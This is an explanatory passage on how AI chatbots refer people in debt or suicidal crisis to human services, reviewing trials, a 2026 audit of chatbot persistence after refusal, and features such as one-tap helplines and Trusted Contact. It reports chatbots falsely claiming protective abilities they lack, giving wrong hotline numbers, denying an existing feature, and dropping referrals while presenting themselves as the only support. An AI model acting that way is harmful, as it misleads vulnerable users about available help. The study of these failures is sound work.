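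Referrals also tend to go to a small number of organisations. The service that Carnes and colleagues studied used 82 community organisations but sent most people to about a tenth of them. A chatbot with millions of users could concentrate referrals much more if it gave everyone in debt the same phone number.

### Which parts of the job a chatbot could do

A chatbot that names a debt advice line and leaves the user to call is using the signposting model, however long or kind the conversation was.

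Chatbots could still take on some of a link worker's tasks. Link workers told White and colleagues that clients often came with one problem but turned out to have several, which emerged only through patient questioning. A chatbot could ask such questions at length and explain what a first appointment involves. With a good directory, it could find services the user had never heard of. It could also make the referral, if the service accepted one and the user agreed.

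A chatbot cannot go with someone to their first session, and it can miss problems the user does not think to mention. In the Ecorys evaluation, one link worker visited the home of a client who had asked for help with benefits, and found mould and a deteriorating interior. The client later moved to a refurbished home. A chatbot would have known about the mould only if the client had mentioned it or sent a photo.

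Trust is harder to judge. *Patient buy-in to social prescribing through link workers* (2024), which drew on interviews with 61 patients, found that many were unsure what a link worker was when they agreed to the referral. They came to trust the link worker because that person was warm, knowledgeable and reliable. Some people may come to trust a chatbot for similar reasons. However, a link worker can use that trust to introduce the client to someone the worker knows at a local group, which would be difficult for a chatbot without a working relationship with the group. The study did not interview anyone who had turned down social prescribing, and some of those people might prefer software.

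A chatbot could also take the GP's place and send people to a link worker. Some people would drop out at this extra step, so it helps only if the link worker makes up for the loss. Among the US crisis line callers, 24% followed through on a referral to social services. If a chatbot got the same share of people to an advice service by sending them there directly, and 70% of those it sent to a link worker saw one, the link worker would have to get just over a third of the people they saw to the service to match it. In one of the programmes above the figure was 58%, though its clients may have been easier to help.

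The extra step makes most sense for people with several connected problems and no deadline. A link worker could help the tenant with both his arrears and his low mood. But if he has a court date in two weeks, he needs a debt adviser sooner than a link worker is likely to finish assessing his needs.

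## Answering reluctance and refusal in the conversation

When a client hesitates over a service, a link worker can ask what is putting them off. A chatbot could do the same, though today's chatbots rarely do. The closest tests so far come from simple automated tools for people with suicidal thoughts. One raised the share of people who reported using crisis services, but a similar tool on a Dutch helpline's website did not send more people to the helpline.

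### Why people decline

Some people decline human help because they worry about what others will think of them, and some because they cannot get or afford an appointment. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026), a study of 395 users of an AI emotional support tool called Ash, separates shame, stigma and fear of judgement from obstacles such as cost and insurance. Reassurance from a chatbot may help someone who is ashamed, but someone who cannot pay for a therapist needs a cheaper service.

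For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) held online discussions with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Participants did not want to burden people who cared about them, and they feared that anyone they told would start watching them for warning signs. One had mentioned their mental health before and been told they were making it up. Others did not know how to put their feelings into words. A chatbot might be able to help with the wording by drafting an opening message with the user.

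Suicidal thoughts can also make people less willing to accept help, a pattern that psychologists call help negation. One explanation is that acute distress makes it harder to think of any solution other than avoiding the problem. If so, the people who most need a service will often turn it down.

Some users feel they have already asked for help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, both the people who had used AI in a crisis and the experts saw turning to a chatbot as a form of help-seeking. A reply that only tells users to talk to someone can seem to dismiss the step they have just taken.

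Past experience can be a good reason to decline a referral. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 74 US adults with recent suicidal thoughts. The 25 who had called a crisis line rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. They already know what a crisis line is, so explaining it again is unlikely to change their minds.

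### The Koko trial

A barrier reduction intervention is a short exchange that asks why someone is unwilling to use a service and responds to the reason they give. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested an automated one on Koko, an anonymous network where people post about stressful situations and other users help them see those situations differently. In a separate survey, Koko's users had an average age of 18.

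Over six weeks in 2017, Koko's software randomly assigned each of 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service. A machine learning classifier then screened posts for signs of serious, imminent harm, and three moderators reviewed its less confident classifications. This process flagged 1,580 users, or 5.4% of those who posted. About a third of them told Koko that they were not in crisis or had been writing about someone else. The researchers kept these users in the trial because a person who fears a visit from the police might deny being in danger.

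All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 users in the control group then carried on using Koko as usual. The 775 in the treatment group were first asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% answered "very likely", and those users continued without further questions.

The rest saw a menu of five possible reasons for not using the services and could choose more than one. Just over half (53.1%) chose "I just want to chat", 42.5% did not want the police called, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals, and 13.7% had no phone. Each choice led to a few sentences that acknowledged the concern and tried to correct any misunderstanding. For example, users who were afraid of the police read that emergency visits happen in fewer than 1% of cases.

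Koko later asked users whether they had tried any of the services, and the typical reply came about 11 hours after the user saw the list. Of the 652 people who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had. The difference is one extra person reporting that they tried a service for every 11 in the treatment group, or one for every 23 if everyone who did not answer had tried none.

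The gain among reluctant users may have been somewhat larger. In the treatment group, 69% of the "very likely" users and 43% of the others reported using a service. Koko did not ask the control group how likely they were to use one. But if that group had the same mix of users, and 69% of its "very likely" members also used a service, then about 32% of its reluctant members did. The menu would then have raised use among reluctant users from about 32% to 43%.

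This calculation assumes that the question itself had no effect, but it may well have had one, since being asked to be honest about a plan might lead some people to act on it. The researchers also found no link between using a service and any particular reason or the number of answers a person read, although the groups were too small to rule one out. The trial therefore shows that the whole package probably helped, but it doesn't show whether the facts in the package contributed.

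"Tried" is also a loose measure. Among users who had said they were not in crisis, 40.7% later reported trying a crisis service, about the same as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these users had been in crisis after all. People may instead have counted opening a link as trying a service. The data does not show which service the person tried in more than four in ten of the reported uses, so the 48.9% is not a referral completion rate.

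Users who named a service usually named one they could text. In the treatment group, 18.5% reported using Crisis Text Line and 5.2% a suicide hotline. People who describe a problem by typing may be more willing to keep typing than to make a call.

### No immediate effect at a Dutch helpline

About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention. Around 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than one in ten of those who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a trial aimed at raising this proportion with an approach modelled on Koko's.

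The trial randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline, and 772 completed it. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The intervention group then read a message addressing that reason, with friendly advice, a quotation from someone who had sought help, and two from counsellors. The control group read the website's usual general advice. At the end, each person could click a button to leave or one to go to the helpline.

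Of the people who got tailored messages, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group. Allowing for chance, the messages' effect could be anywhere from lowering clicks by about 9 percentage points to raising them by about 4. People who got the messages were also slightly less likely to finish the trial (60% compared with 66%), perhaps because they had more to read.

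The messages did slightly increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later. On a five-point scale, both groups started at 2.4, and the intervention group finished at 2.78 and the control group at 2.55. This difference probably means few extra contacts. In the same trial, people who started one point higher on the scale had 1.23 times the odds of clicking through. If the same relationship held for the tailored messages' gain of about 0.2 points, clicks would rise by only about one percentage point.

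### Why the two trials differ

The results differ by more than chance would easily produce, and the simplest explanation is that the control groups differed. Koko's control group saw only a list of services. The Dutch control group was also asked to consider why they were reluctant, and then read advice to get in touch. If most of the benefit comes from asking people why they are reluctant, Koko's trial would detect it and the Dutch trial would not, because both Dutch groups were asked.

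About a third of each Dutch group went to the helpline, far more than the usual share of people who take the self-test, which fits this explanation. But these people had volunteered for a study, and the last screen made them choose between the helpline and leaving. Neither trial had a group that got the question but no answer, which would be the best way to test this explanation.

The trials also measured different things at different times. The Dutch researchers recorded clicks, but only within minutes of the message, and someone who clicked may not have spoken to a counsellor. Because the helpline is anonymous, they could not tell who contacted it the next day. Koko gave people several hours to act, but relied on their own reports. Users Koko had just encouraged to use a service may have felt more pressure to say they had, which would exaggerate the effect.

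The Koko study and the Dutch trial also offered users different reasons to choose from. When Koko's researchers analysed 245 users' explanations for avoiding crisis services, 13% said that they were not really in danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers left this reason out of the options because they could not tell whether a user was wrong about it, and they worried that contradicting someone would make them less likely to seek help. The Dutch trial included two similar reasons, and 39% of participants chose one of them. It may be much easier to correct a false belief about the police than to persuade someone that their problem is serious enough to need help.

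### Later tests of the same idea

Many social media platforms automatically show a hotline number to anyone who posts or searches for something like "suicide". In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial on social media to see whether a single-session intervention, a short programme completed in one sitting, would do more for young people's hope and help-seeking than an automatic hotline number. Coppersmith and colleagues report that a brief automated intervention of this kind also increased reported use of crisis resources. Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, is an author of both this trial and the original one, so the favourable results do not come from fully independent teams.

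Coppersmith and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Koko trial, adapted Koko's method into a phone tool called ResourceBot. For two weeks, their 74 participants answered several short surveys a day. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, the tool offered crisis services, asked what might stop them from using one, and responded to that reason. It ran at most once a day for each person.

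The researchers sent ResourceBot 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. In a follow-up survey an hour later, the researchers asked whether they had used a crisis service. Nobody said yes in any of the 165 responses. People said that they had not thought a service would help (46% of responses), that they had handled things alone (42%), or that it seemed like too much time or effort (20%).

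The study shows that people can willingly use a tool like ResourceBot without contacting the service it recommends. It does not rule out an effect, because an hour is a short time and there was no control group. Before the study began, 49 of the 74 participants had said that crisis lines would not help them. Some also saw the same answers several times, which probably made the answers less persuasive.

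Another trial might have helped resolve the disagreement. Harvard's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk* was to test a barrier reduction intervention on RallyPoint, a social network for US service members and veterans. The trial registry lists it as terminated.

This table matches the main reasons in these studies with suggested replies for a chatbot. Only the reply about the police closely follows one that researchers have tested.

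| Reason for declining | How common it was | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Just wants to chat | 53.1% of reluctant Koko users | Offer a service with text or web chat |
| Does not want the police called | 42.5% of reluctant Koko users | Explain how rarely this happens, and when it does |
| Problem is not serious enough | 27.1% of Dutch participants | Describe the kinds of problem the service deals with |
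| Contact would not help | 20.6% of Dutch participants; 46% of ResourceBot follow-ups | Ask what happened last time and suggest a different kind of service |
| Afraid to talk about feelings | 18.9% of Dutch participants | Help the person write a first sentence |
| Would rather solve it alone | 12.3% of Dutch participants | Help them do so, and mention what would make advice more urgent |

Unlike a fixed menu, a chatbot that can hold a conversation lets users give reasons that nobody anticipated. If a crisis line has let someone down, the chatbot can also ask what happened. However, its answers are harder to check in advance. Koko's researchers wrote and reviewed each of their answers, while a chatbot might make up a reassuring fact about a service's opening hours or privacy rules.

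### What chatbots do when a user says no

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies to test what happens after a user refuses outside help. Each conversation began with a statement about suicide, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. The simulated user declined outside help, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," until the chatbot stopped recommending it or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

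Nearly every first reply recommended outside help, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after a refusal. The researchers measured persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

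This table shows a selection of the chatbots. The middle two columns cover only the replies they gave after a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies that asked about barriers | Replies that asked about safety | Conversations in which it recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
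| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 91.3% | 0.1% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 0.0% | 12.2% | 79.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

A chatbot could stop recommending outside help and still respond to the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, but asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal. It also returned to the recommendation in three quarters of conversations after the user changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe.

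Chatbots rarely asked why a user was declining help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When a user declined a crisis line, for example, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This may comfort a lonely user, and the reply also asked about safety, but it did not suggest anyone else the user could contact.

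Nepal and colleagues compare this with gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them to it. An important part of persuading them is working out what keeps them from accepting help. The most persistent chatbots repeated the referral without doing this, while the least persistent stopped trying to connect the person to anyone.

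The researchers tested an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Average persistence fell by about half for the two OpenAI pairs and was already close to zero for the two Claude pairs. The audit cannot show why persistence fell. Developers may have been trying to make their chatbots less repetitive, which many users would welcome.

How long a chatbot persisted also depended more on which chatbot it was than on how much danger the user was in. On average, chatbots kept recommending help through 3.0 refusals when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 when the user had stated an intention to act. The difference was clearer after the change of subject, when they recommended help again in 40% of the conversations about a passive wish and 68% of those about intent.

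A higher persistence score is not necessarily better. A chatbot would score zero if it responded to the first refusal by asking what made calling difficult, without repeating its recommendation. Such a question also had little chance of working, because the simulated user was scripted never to explain. A real person might say they were afraid of the police, or change their mind.

The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces with no added instructions, so the consumer apps may behave differently. More importantly, no real people took part and the audit did not measure help-seeking, so it cannot show how much persistence is best. Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after someone refuses crisis help once, but they also conclude that repetition alone is not enough.

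California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services since January 2026. In the audit, nearly every reply at the start of a conversation would have met that requirement. According to Nepal and colleagues, current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do when the user turns the referral down.

### How it feels to be redirected

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a chatbot declines to discuss something and sends the user elsewhere. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The examples they showed participants came mostly from news reports and Reddit, where people tend to describe bad experiences, and the participants were volunteers. The study is therefore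 better evidence of why a referral can go wrong than of how often it does.

One user had been chatting with an AI about how alcohol affected him as he got older when it told him to see a doctor. He found this "infantilizing" because he already knew that doctors existed. He compared it to the label on a headache remedy that tells people to see a doctor if the pain lasts three days, advice he thought nobody followed. The suggestion also ended a conversation he had been enjoying.

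Another user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. His experience is a reason not to judge a referral only by the user's initial reaction. Survey participants also rated the long-term effects of being redirected more favourably than the short-term effects (4.07 versus 3.49 on a seven-point scale).

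A third user avoided the US crisis line 988 because she feared a police visit and the loss of her privacy. Koko's answer about the police is weak here because the figure of under 1% is an average across all cases, including many in which nobody is in immediate danger. Tang and colleagues point out that US crisis lines may trace a person's location or send the police if they believe the risk is imminent, which is presumably more likely when someone tells a counsellor that they have a plan. An honest reply would explain this, even if it persuades fewer people to call.

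The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, because they thought it too risky for an AI to handle a crisis. But one warned that giving someone only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested giving the person some control by asking whether they would be more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line. ResourceBot asked a similar question, and people chose text services 81 times and phone services 19 times.

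Another professional suggested that a chatbot could check later whether the user had called anyone, and use people's dislike of disappointing someone they have a relationship with. The check-in seems useful, but the appeal to disappointment is risky. A user who feels guilty might stop using the chatbot, lie about having called, or contact a service that is wrong for them. A developer who rewarded a model for completed referrals could encourage this kind of pressure.

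### What a better exchange could look like

Most referrals do not involve a crisis, and researchers have not tested these methods on everyday problems such as debt. The same approach could still work for such problems. In an invented conversation, the chatbot suggests a debt advice line to the tenant who is two months behind on his rent, and he replies that he does not really want to ring them.

The chatbot tells him that this is fine and asks what puts him off, instead of repeating the number. It mentions that some people think their debts are too small, some worry about being judged and others just hate phone calls, but that his reason may be different. These examples make the question easier to answer, especially for someone who is embarrassed.

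The tenant says the line is probably for people who are about to lose their homes. The chatbot can check this, so it looks at the service's website and finds that advisers help people at any stage of rent arrears, the advice is free and there is a web chat. It tells him this in two sentences and asks whether he would prefer the web chat or the phone number. If the website did not make clear who could use the service, the chatbot would tell him so and suggest that he first ask the service whether it can help him.

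He might choose the web chat. If he says he would still rather sort it out himself, the chatbot accepts this and offers to help him write to his landlord with a realistic repayment plan. It mentions once that he should get advice quickly if he receives a court letter or an eviction notice, because these can come with deadlines. It then helps with the letter to his landlord, without adding the advice line's number to the end of every reply.

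The tenant also said he had felt low for weeks, so the chatbot asks separately how he is coping. He refused debt advice, but he might still agree to see a GP. If he said he was thinking about suicide, the chatbot would have a much stronger reason to keep trying to connect him with someone. If he comes back a week later with a court letter, the chatbot can reasonably suggest the debt advice line again, because his situation has changed.

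## Connecting the person directly from the chat

Once the tenant agrees to try the debt advice line, he still has to find it, contact it and explain his situation again. A chatbot could do some of that work for him. This table lists seven designs, starting with the one that does the least.

| Design | What the person no longer has to do | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Names a service | Work out what kind of help exists | Knowledge of suitable services |
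| Links to a local service | Search for one that covers their area | Their location and an accurate directory |
| Offers a one-tap call, text or chat | Copy a number or hunt for the right page | A working contact route, but no personal details |
| Fills in the referral form | Type out their details and their problem | Consent to send both to the service |
| Books an appointment | Wait for the service to offer a time | The same consent, plus access to the service's calendar |
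| Transfers the person live, with a summary | Make the call and start from the beginning | Consent to share the summary, and a worker who is free |
| Checks in later | Remember to act, or start again alone after a failed attempt | Permission to send messages and to keep a record of the referral |

A one-tap button is still a cold referral, while a completed form or a booked appointment is an assisted referral. A live transfer is a warm handoff only if the system also introduces the person to the worker.

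### Numbers that reach the right place

Chatbots often get even the simplest design partly wrong. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and a checklist for each conversation. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help, such as referring the user to the specific crisis service the situation called for.

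Most of these incomplete replies offered some route to a human. Only 5.5% came from conversations with no route at all, and these made up about 2% of the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis. The scoring also covered only the model's last reply, so the model got no credit for a helpline it had named two messages earlier.

A bigger problem is that the number a chatbot gives may not work where the user lives. In a test of 29 chatbots described by Scienceline, 23 suggested emergency care, and 18 of those first gave numbers for another country. *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Wroclaw Medical University, lists wrong numbers among the biggest errors. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models commonly gave generic or US contacts even though the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. When Futurism tested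 Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, it frequently gave wrong hotline numbers, some with the wrong number of digits.

A model that writes a phone number from memory can make this kind of mistake, so it is safer to take the number from a directory. ChatGPT and Claude both use ThroughLine's directory, which the company advertises as having more than 1,500 verified services and being maintained daily. ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* claims that half of the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. ThroughLine sells access to its own directory, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

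Finding the right service in a directory also requires the user's location. The country is usually enough for a national crisis line, but a debt or housing service may cover only one council area, and a chatbot can easily get the area wrong if it guesses from the user's internet connection. It could ask for a postcode instead and explain why.

The directory also has to cover the right kind of problem. If the tenant mentioned feeling low, ChatGPT might show him a crisis helpline. But according to OpenAI's guidance, these lines are not designed for housing or legal needs, and counsellors may send people who want financial advice elsewhere. He would then need a second referral to get help with his rent.

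### One-tap contact in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

In April 2026, Google changed how Gemini handles a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. *An update on our mental health work* (Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel that lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline, or visit its website. Once the panel appears, the option to contact the hotline stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

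Claude shows a banner instead. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from the model triggers it. The user can dismiss the banner, and it does not appear again for about two hours. This may make it less annoying for someone writing a novel about suicide, but an option that stays on screen may suit someone who needs an hour to decide.

Claude's banner can also lead to a safety plan from Koko, the organisation behind the barrier reduction trial. The plan is a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and takes about five minutes to make. Anthropic suggests filling it in while waiting for a helpline to answer. This may help someone through the wait, but completing the plan does not count as first contact.

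Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sends the user's conversation to the helpline, so the user has to explain everything again. If the chatbot has helped draft an opening message, the user could paste it into the helpline's chat, which would save some effort without the company sending anything.

One-tap contact can still fail. A call button may do nothing on a laptop, and a parent in the next room may overhear a call. Koko and ResourceBot users mostly chose text services, so letting people choose how to make contact could matter more than saving them from dialling.

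### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering a feature that connects a user in danger with a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user chooses one other adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation describing the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.

Automated systems then monitor for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If they detect it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

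If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text or in-app message. The message gives the general reason (self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way), encourages the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance on sensitive conversations. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

The feature lets people make a difficult decision while they are calm, and both the user and the contact have to agree to it. But the contact is not a trained worker and might be asleep or on a plane when the message arrives. The brief message protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact unsure how urgent the situation is. Human review should prevent some false alarms, but an hour is a long time to wait if the user has already taken an overdose. ChatGPT still suggests emergency services and helplines for that situation.

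People also have to know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that neither its reporter, who used ChatGPT, nor her editor had seen it mentioned. A producer created a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it confirmed that the feature existed only after the reporter insisted.

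OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice conversations, and that in text chats ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That could be too late to help the same night, because the chosen contact has to accept an invitation first. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

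The feature may work best for people who already confide in someone. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple, and people in its peer support groups had asked for this kind of option. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome that belief. They may also have nobody to nominate.

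### Forms and bookings in NHS Talking Therapies

A chatbot can send a completed referral form only to a service that has agreed to receive it. Limbic Access, a commercial chatbot, does this on the websites of several NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression in England. NHS England's *Using an AI chatbot to streamline mental health referrals* describes it as replacing a long form that discouraged patients.

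The chatbot first checks whether the visitor's age and location fit the service, so people who do not qualify find out before they answer many questions. It then collects eligible visitors' contact details and asks whether they would like to describe their symptoms. The answers go into the service's electronic records, where the clinician can read them before the first assessment.

Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an ordinary online form. The Mental Elf's review of the study, *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, gives the number of referrals in the three months before and after the launch.

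| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services with the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% |
| Services with an online form | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% |

The published increase for the chatbot services is 15%, which is the number of extra referrals divided by the later total instead of the earlier one. If these services had grown only as fast as the others, they would have received about 3,550 fewer referrals, or roughly 85 fewer per service each month. The chatbot wasn't assigned at random, so some of that difference could come from other efforts to attract patients.

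Referrals rose most among groups that often have trouble getting care. At services with the chatbot, they rose by 40% among Black patients and 39% among Asian patients, compared with 4% and 8% at other services. Some patients liked that no human was involved, but Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* that the online form did not involve a human either. She suggests that the chatbot's encouragement may have kept people going through questions that brought up painful feelings.

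The 17.5% increase was in referrals, the main outcome, not in attendance. The researchers also checked the number of clinical assessments and the waiting times, and found no sign that the chatbot had made either worse. These checks don't show how many of the additional people referred attended an assessment. Sin considers what happened after referral a crucial question, and warns that the chatbot may move the bottleneck to a later stage.

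An earlier study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), covers 64,862 patients at nine services. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic. A third of the patients had referred themselves through the chatbot, and the rest had phoned, used a web form or come through a GP or another service. Chatbot users waited 15.2 days for an assessment, compared with 17.4 days for the others, and 21.9% of them dropped out, compared with 26.7%.

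The dropout figures are not completion rates, though. The study counted patients as dropouts if they cancelled an appointment and did not rebook, and the published statistics suggest that the analysis covered only the half of patients who had started treatment. It would therefore leave out people who never turned up for an assessment.

Chatbot users were probably also a different group from the start. They were twice as likely to recover (58% compared with 27.4%), which seems too large a difference for a referral form alone to explain. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to the symptom information clinicians received in advance. But 46.9% of chatbot users who skipped the symptom questions recovered, so about two thirds of the gap remained without that information. People who refer themselves online may be more motivated, which could explain some of that difference.

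The provider also let patients book an assessment from the chat, but only after they answered the symptom questions. Those who answered waited an average of 15 days, compared with 20.2 days for the 3% who did not. Rollwage and colleagues think booking probably explains this difference. Dropout was about the same in both groups, so booking did not visibly keep more people in care, although the group that skipped the questions was small.

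A general-purpose chatbot would have a harder job than Limbic, whose users had already found the right service's website. If the chatbot filled in a debt advice form from a long conversation, it might enter the wrong amount of rent, or mention the tenant's low mood when he only wanted help with his debts. He should be able to read and correct the whole form before the chatbot sends it. An AI agent with access to a calendar should also ask him which times he can attend, because a missed appointment takes a place from someone else.

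### Bringing a human into the conversation

In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), Whiteside proposed that a chatbot offer to connect a person in acute crisis with 988 and share steps that may lower their stress while they are on the line. This could lead fewer people to hang up while on hold. With the user's permission, the chatbot could also give the counsellor a short summary, though it should let the user remove anything from it.

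A chatbot must not promise a transfer it cannot make. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes models that claim protective abilities they do not have. In every condition of the study's first phase, a Llama model made such claims in every session and never referred the user to a hotline. Someone who believes help is already on its way has less reason to call for it. The software should therefore announce a transfer only after the receiving service has confirmed it.

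Some mental health chatbots have their own clinicians. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a study of the chatbot Sona in which clinicians phoned users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. All participants were adults recruited online, and the app told them beforehand that someone might contact them.

In April 2026, 81 of 624 participants reported such thoughts on a questionnaire. The app showed them crisis numbers immediately, and a clinician first tried to reach them after 11 minutes on average. Clinicians reached 25 of the 81 (31%). In July, the team added software that checked finished conversations for signs of risk, and began texting people who did not answer the phone. The team reached 73 of 172 people (42%). Texting may have helped, but the July participants also had to have at least mild symptoms, so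 they may have been more willing to respond.

These are among the few counts of people who reached a human after an AI system or its app raised an alert. Most people did not make contact, even with a clinician calling within minutes. Some may have been at work, ignored an unknown number or regretted their answer to the questionnaire. The rates also leave out anyone who rang a crisis line themselves.

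Staffing limited the service too. In April, clinicians worked from 8 am to 7.30 pm on weekdays, about a third of the week, and the app gave people the questionnaire only during those hours. By July, clinicians were available 24 hours a day, five days a week. Users of a commercial chatbot can become suicidal at any time, so its operator would also need weekend cover or an arrangement with a service that has it.

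### Check-ins after the chat

A trial among people with eating disorders suggests that automated check-ins can help, a question the trials of human navigators did not settle. In *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues recruited 205 people whose online screening results indicated an eating disorder and who were not in treatment. According to NIMH's *Chatbot encourages people with eating disorders to seek care*, an earlier usability study had left the chatbot's effect on help-seeking for later research.

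The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive up to four parts of the chatbot: general education, motivational interviewing (a way of talking that draws out a person's own reasons to change), personalised service recommendations, and repeated check-ins with reminders. They followed participants for 14 weeks. Those who received the check-ins were more likely to report using mental health services, and none of the other three parts had a significant effect on this.

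People found the chatbot more helpful when it included motivational interviewing or personalised recommendations, but neither clearly led them to use services. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have chosen the wrong designs. The trial was small, so it could have missed modest benefits from the other parts, and people who get repeated reminders might feel more pressure to say they have sought care.

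Getting people to use such a chatbot is itself difficult. In *Rates and correlates of study enrolment and use of a chatbot*, D'Adamo, Grammer and colleagues (2024) report that 6,747 people saw an invitation to the study after the screening test. Only 3.0% enrolled, and 90.2% of those used the chatbot, so it reached about 2.7% of the people invited. Joining a study takes more commitment than opening an app. A chatbot that people already use every day would not have to recruit them, but it would still need their permission to send reminders.

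A reminder can also do harm. A notification that reads "Did you call the domestic abuse line?" could put someone in danger if their partner sees it. The chatbot should let people choose when and how it contacts them, and use neutral wording such as "Do you want to pick up where we left off?"

### Capacity at the receiving service

Rollwage and colleagues report that in 2021–22, 31% of people referred to NHS Talking Therapies left the waiting list before starting treatment. If a crisis line is busy, OpenAI advises people to keep trying or switch to text or chat, and Anthropic also suggests another helpline. This advice is sensible, but someone who took three weeks to make the first call may not try again.

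A fairly small increase in referrals can create a long queue. Suppose the tenant's debt advice line can take 400 new clients a week and currently gets 380. A chatbot then sends it 60 more a week, an increase of 16%. The line falls behind by 40 clients every week, so after ten weeks 400 people are waiting. The queue will keep growing until people give up or the service turns some away.

People referred by chatbots may also need more time. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, October 2026) describes an Irish messaging service that was seeing more young people referred by chatbots. They arrived in greater distress and took longer to calm down. Chatbots may be referring mainly the most distressed users, or people may be waiting longer before they contact a human. Either way, a service that plans only for the number of new contacts will have too few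 staff.

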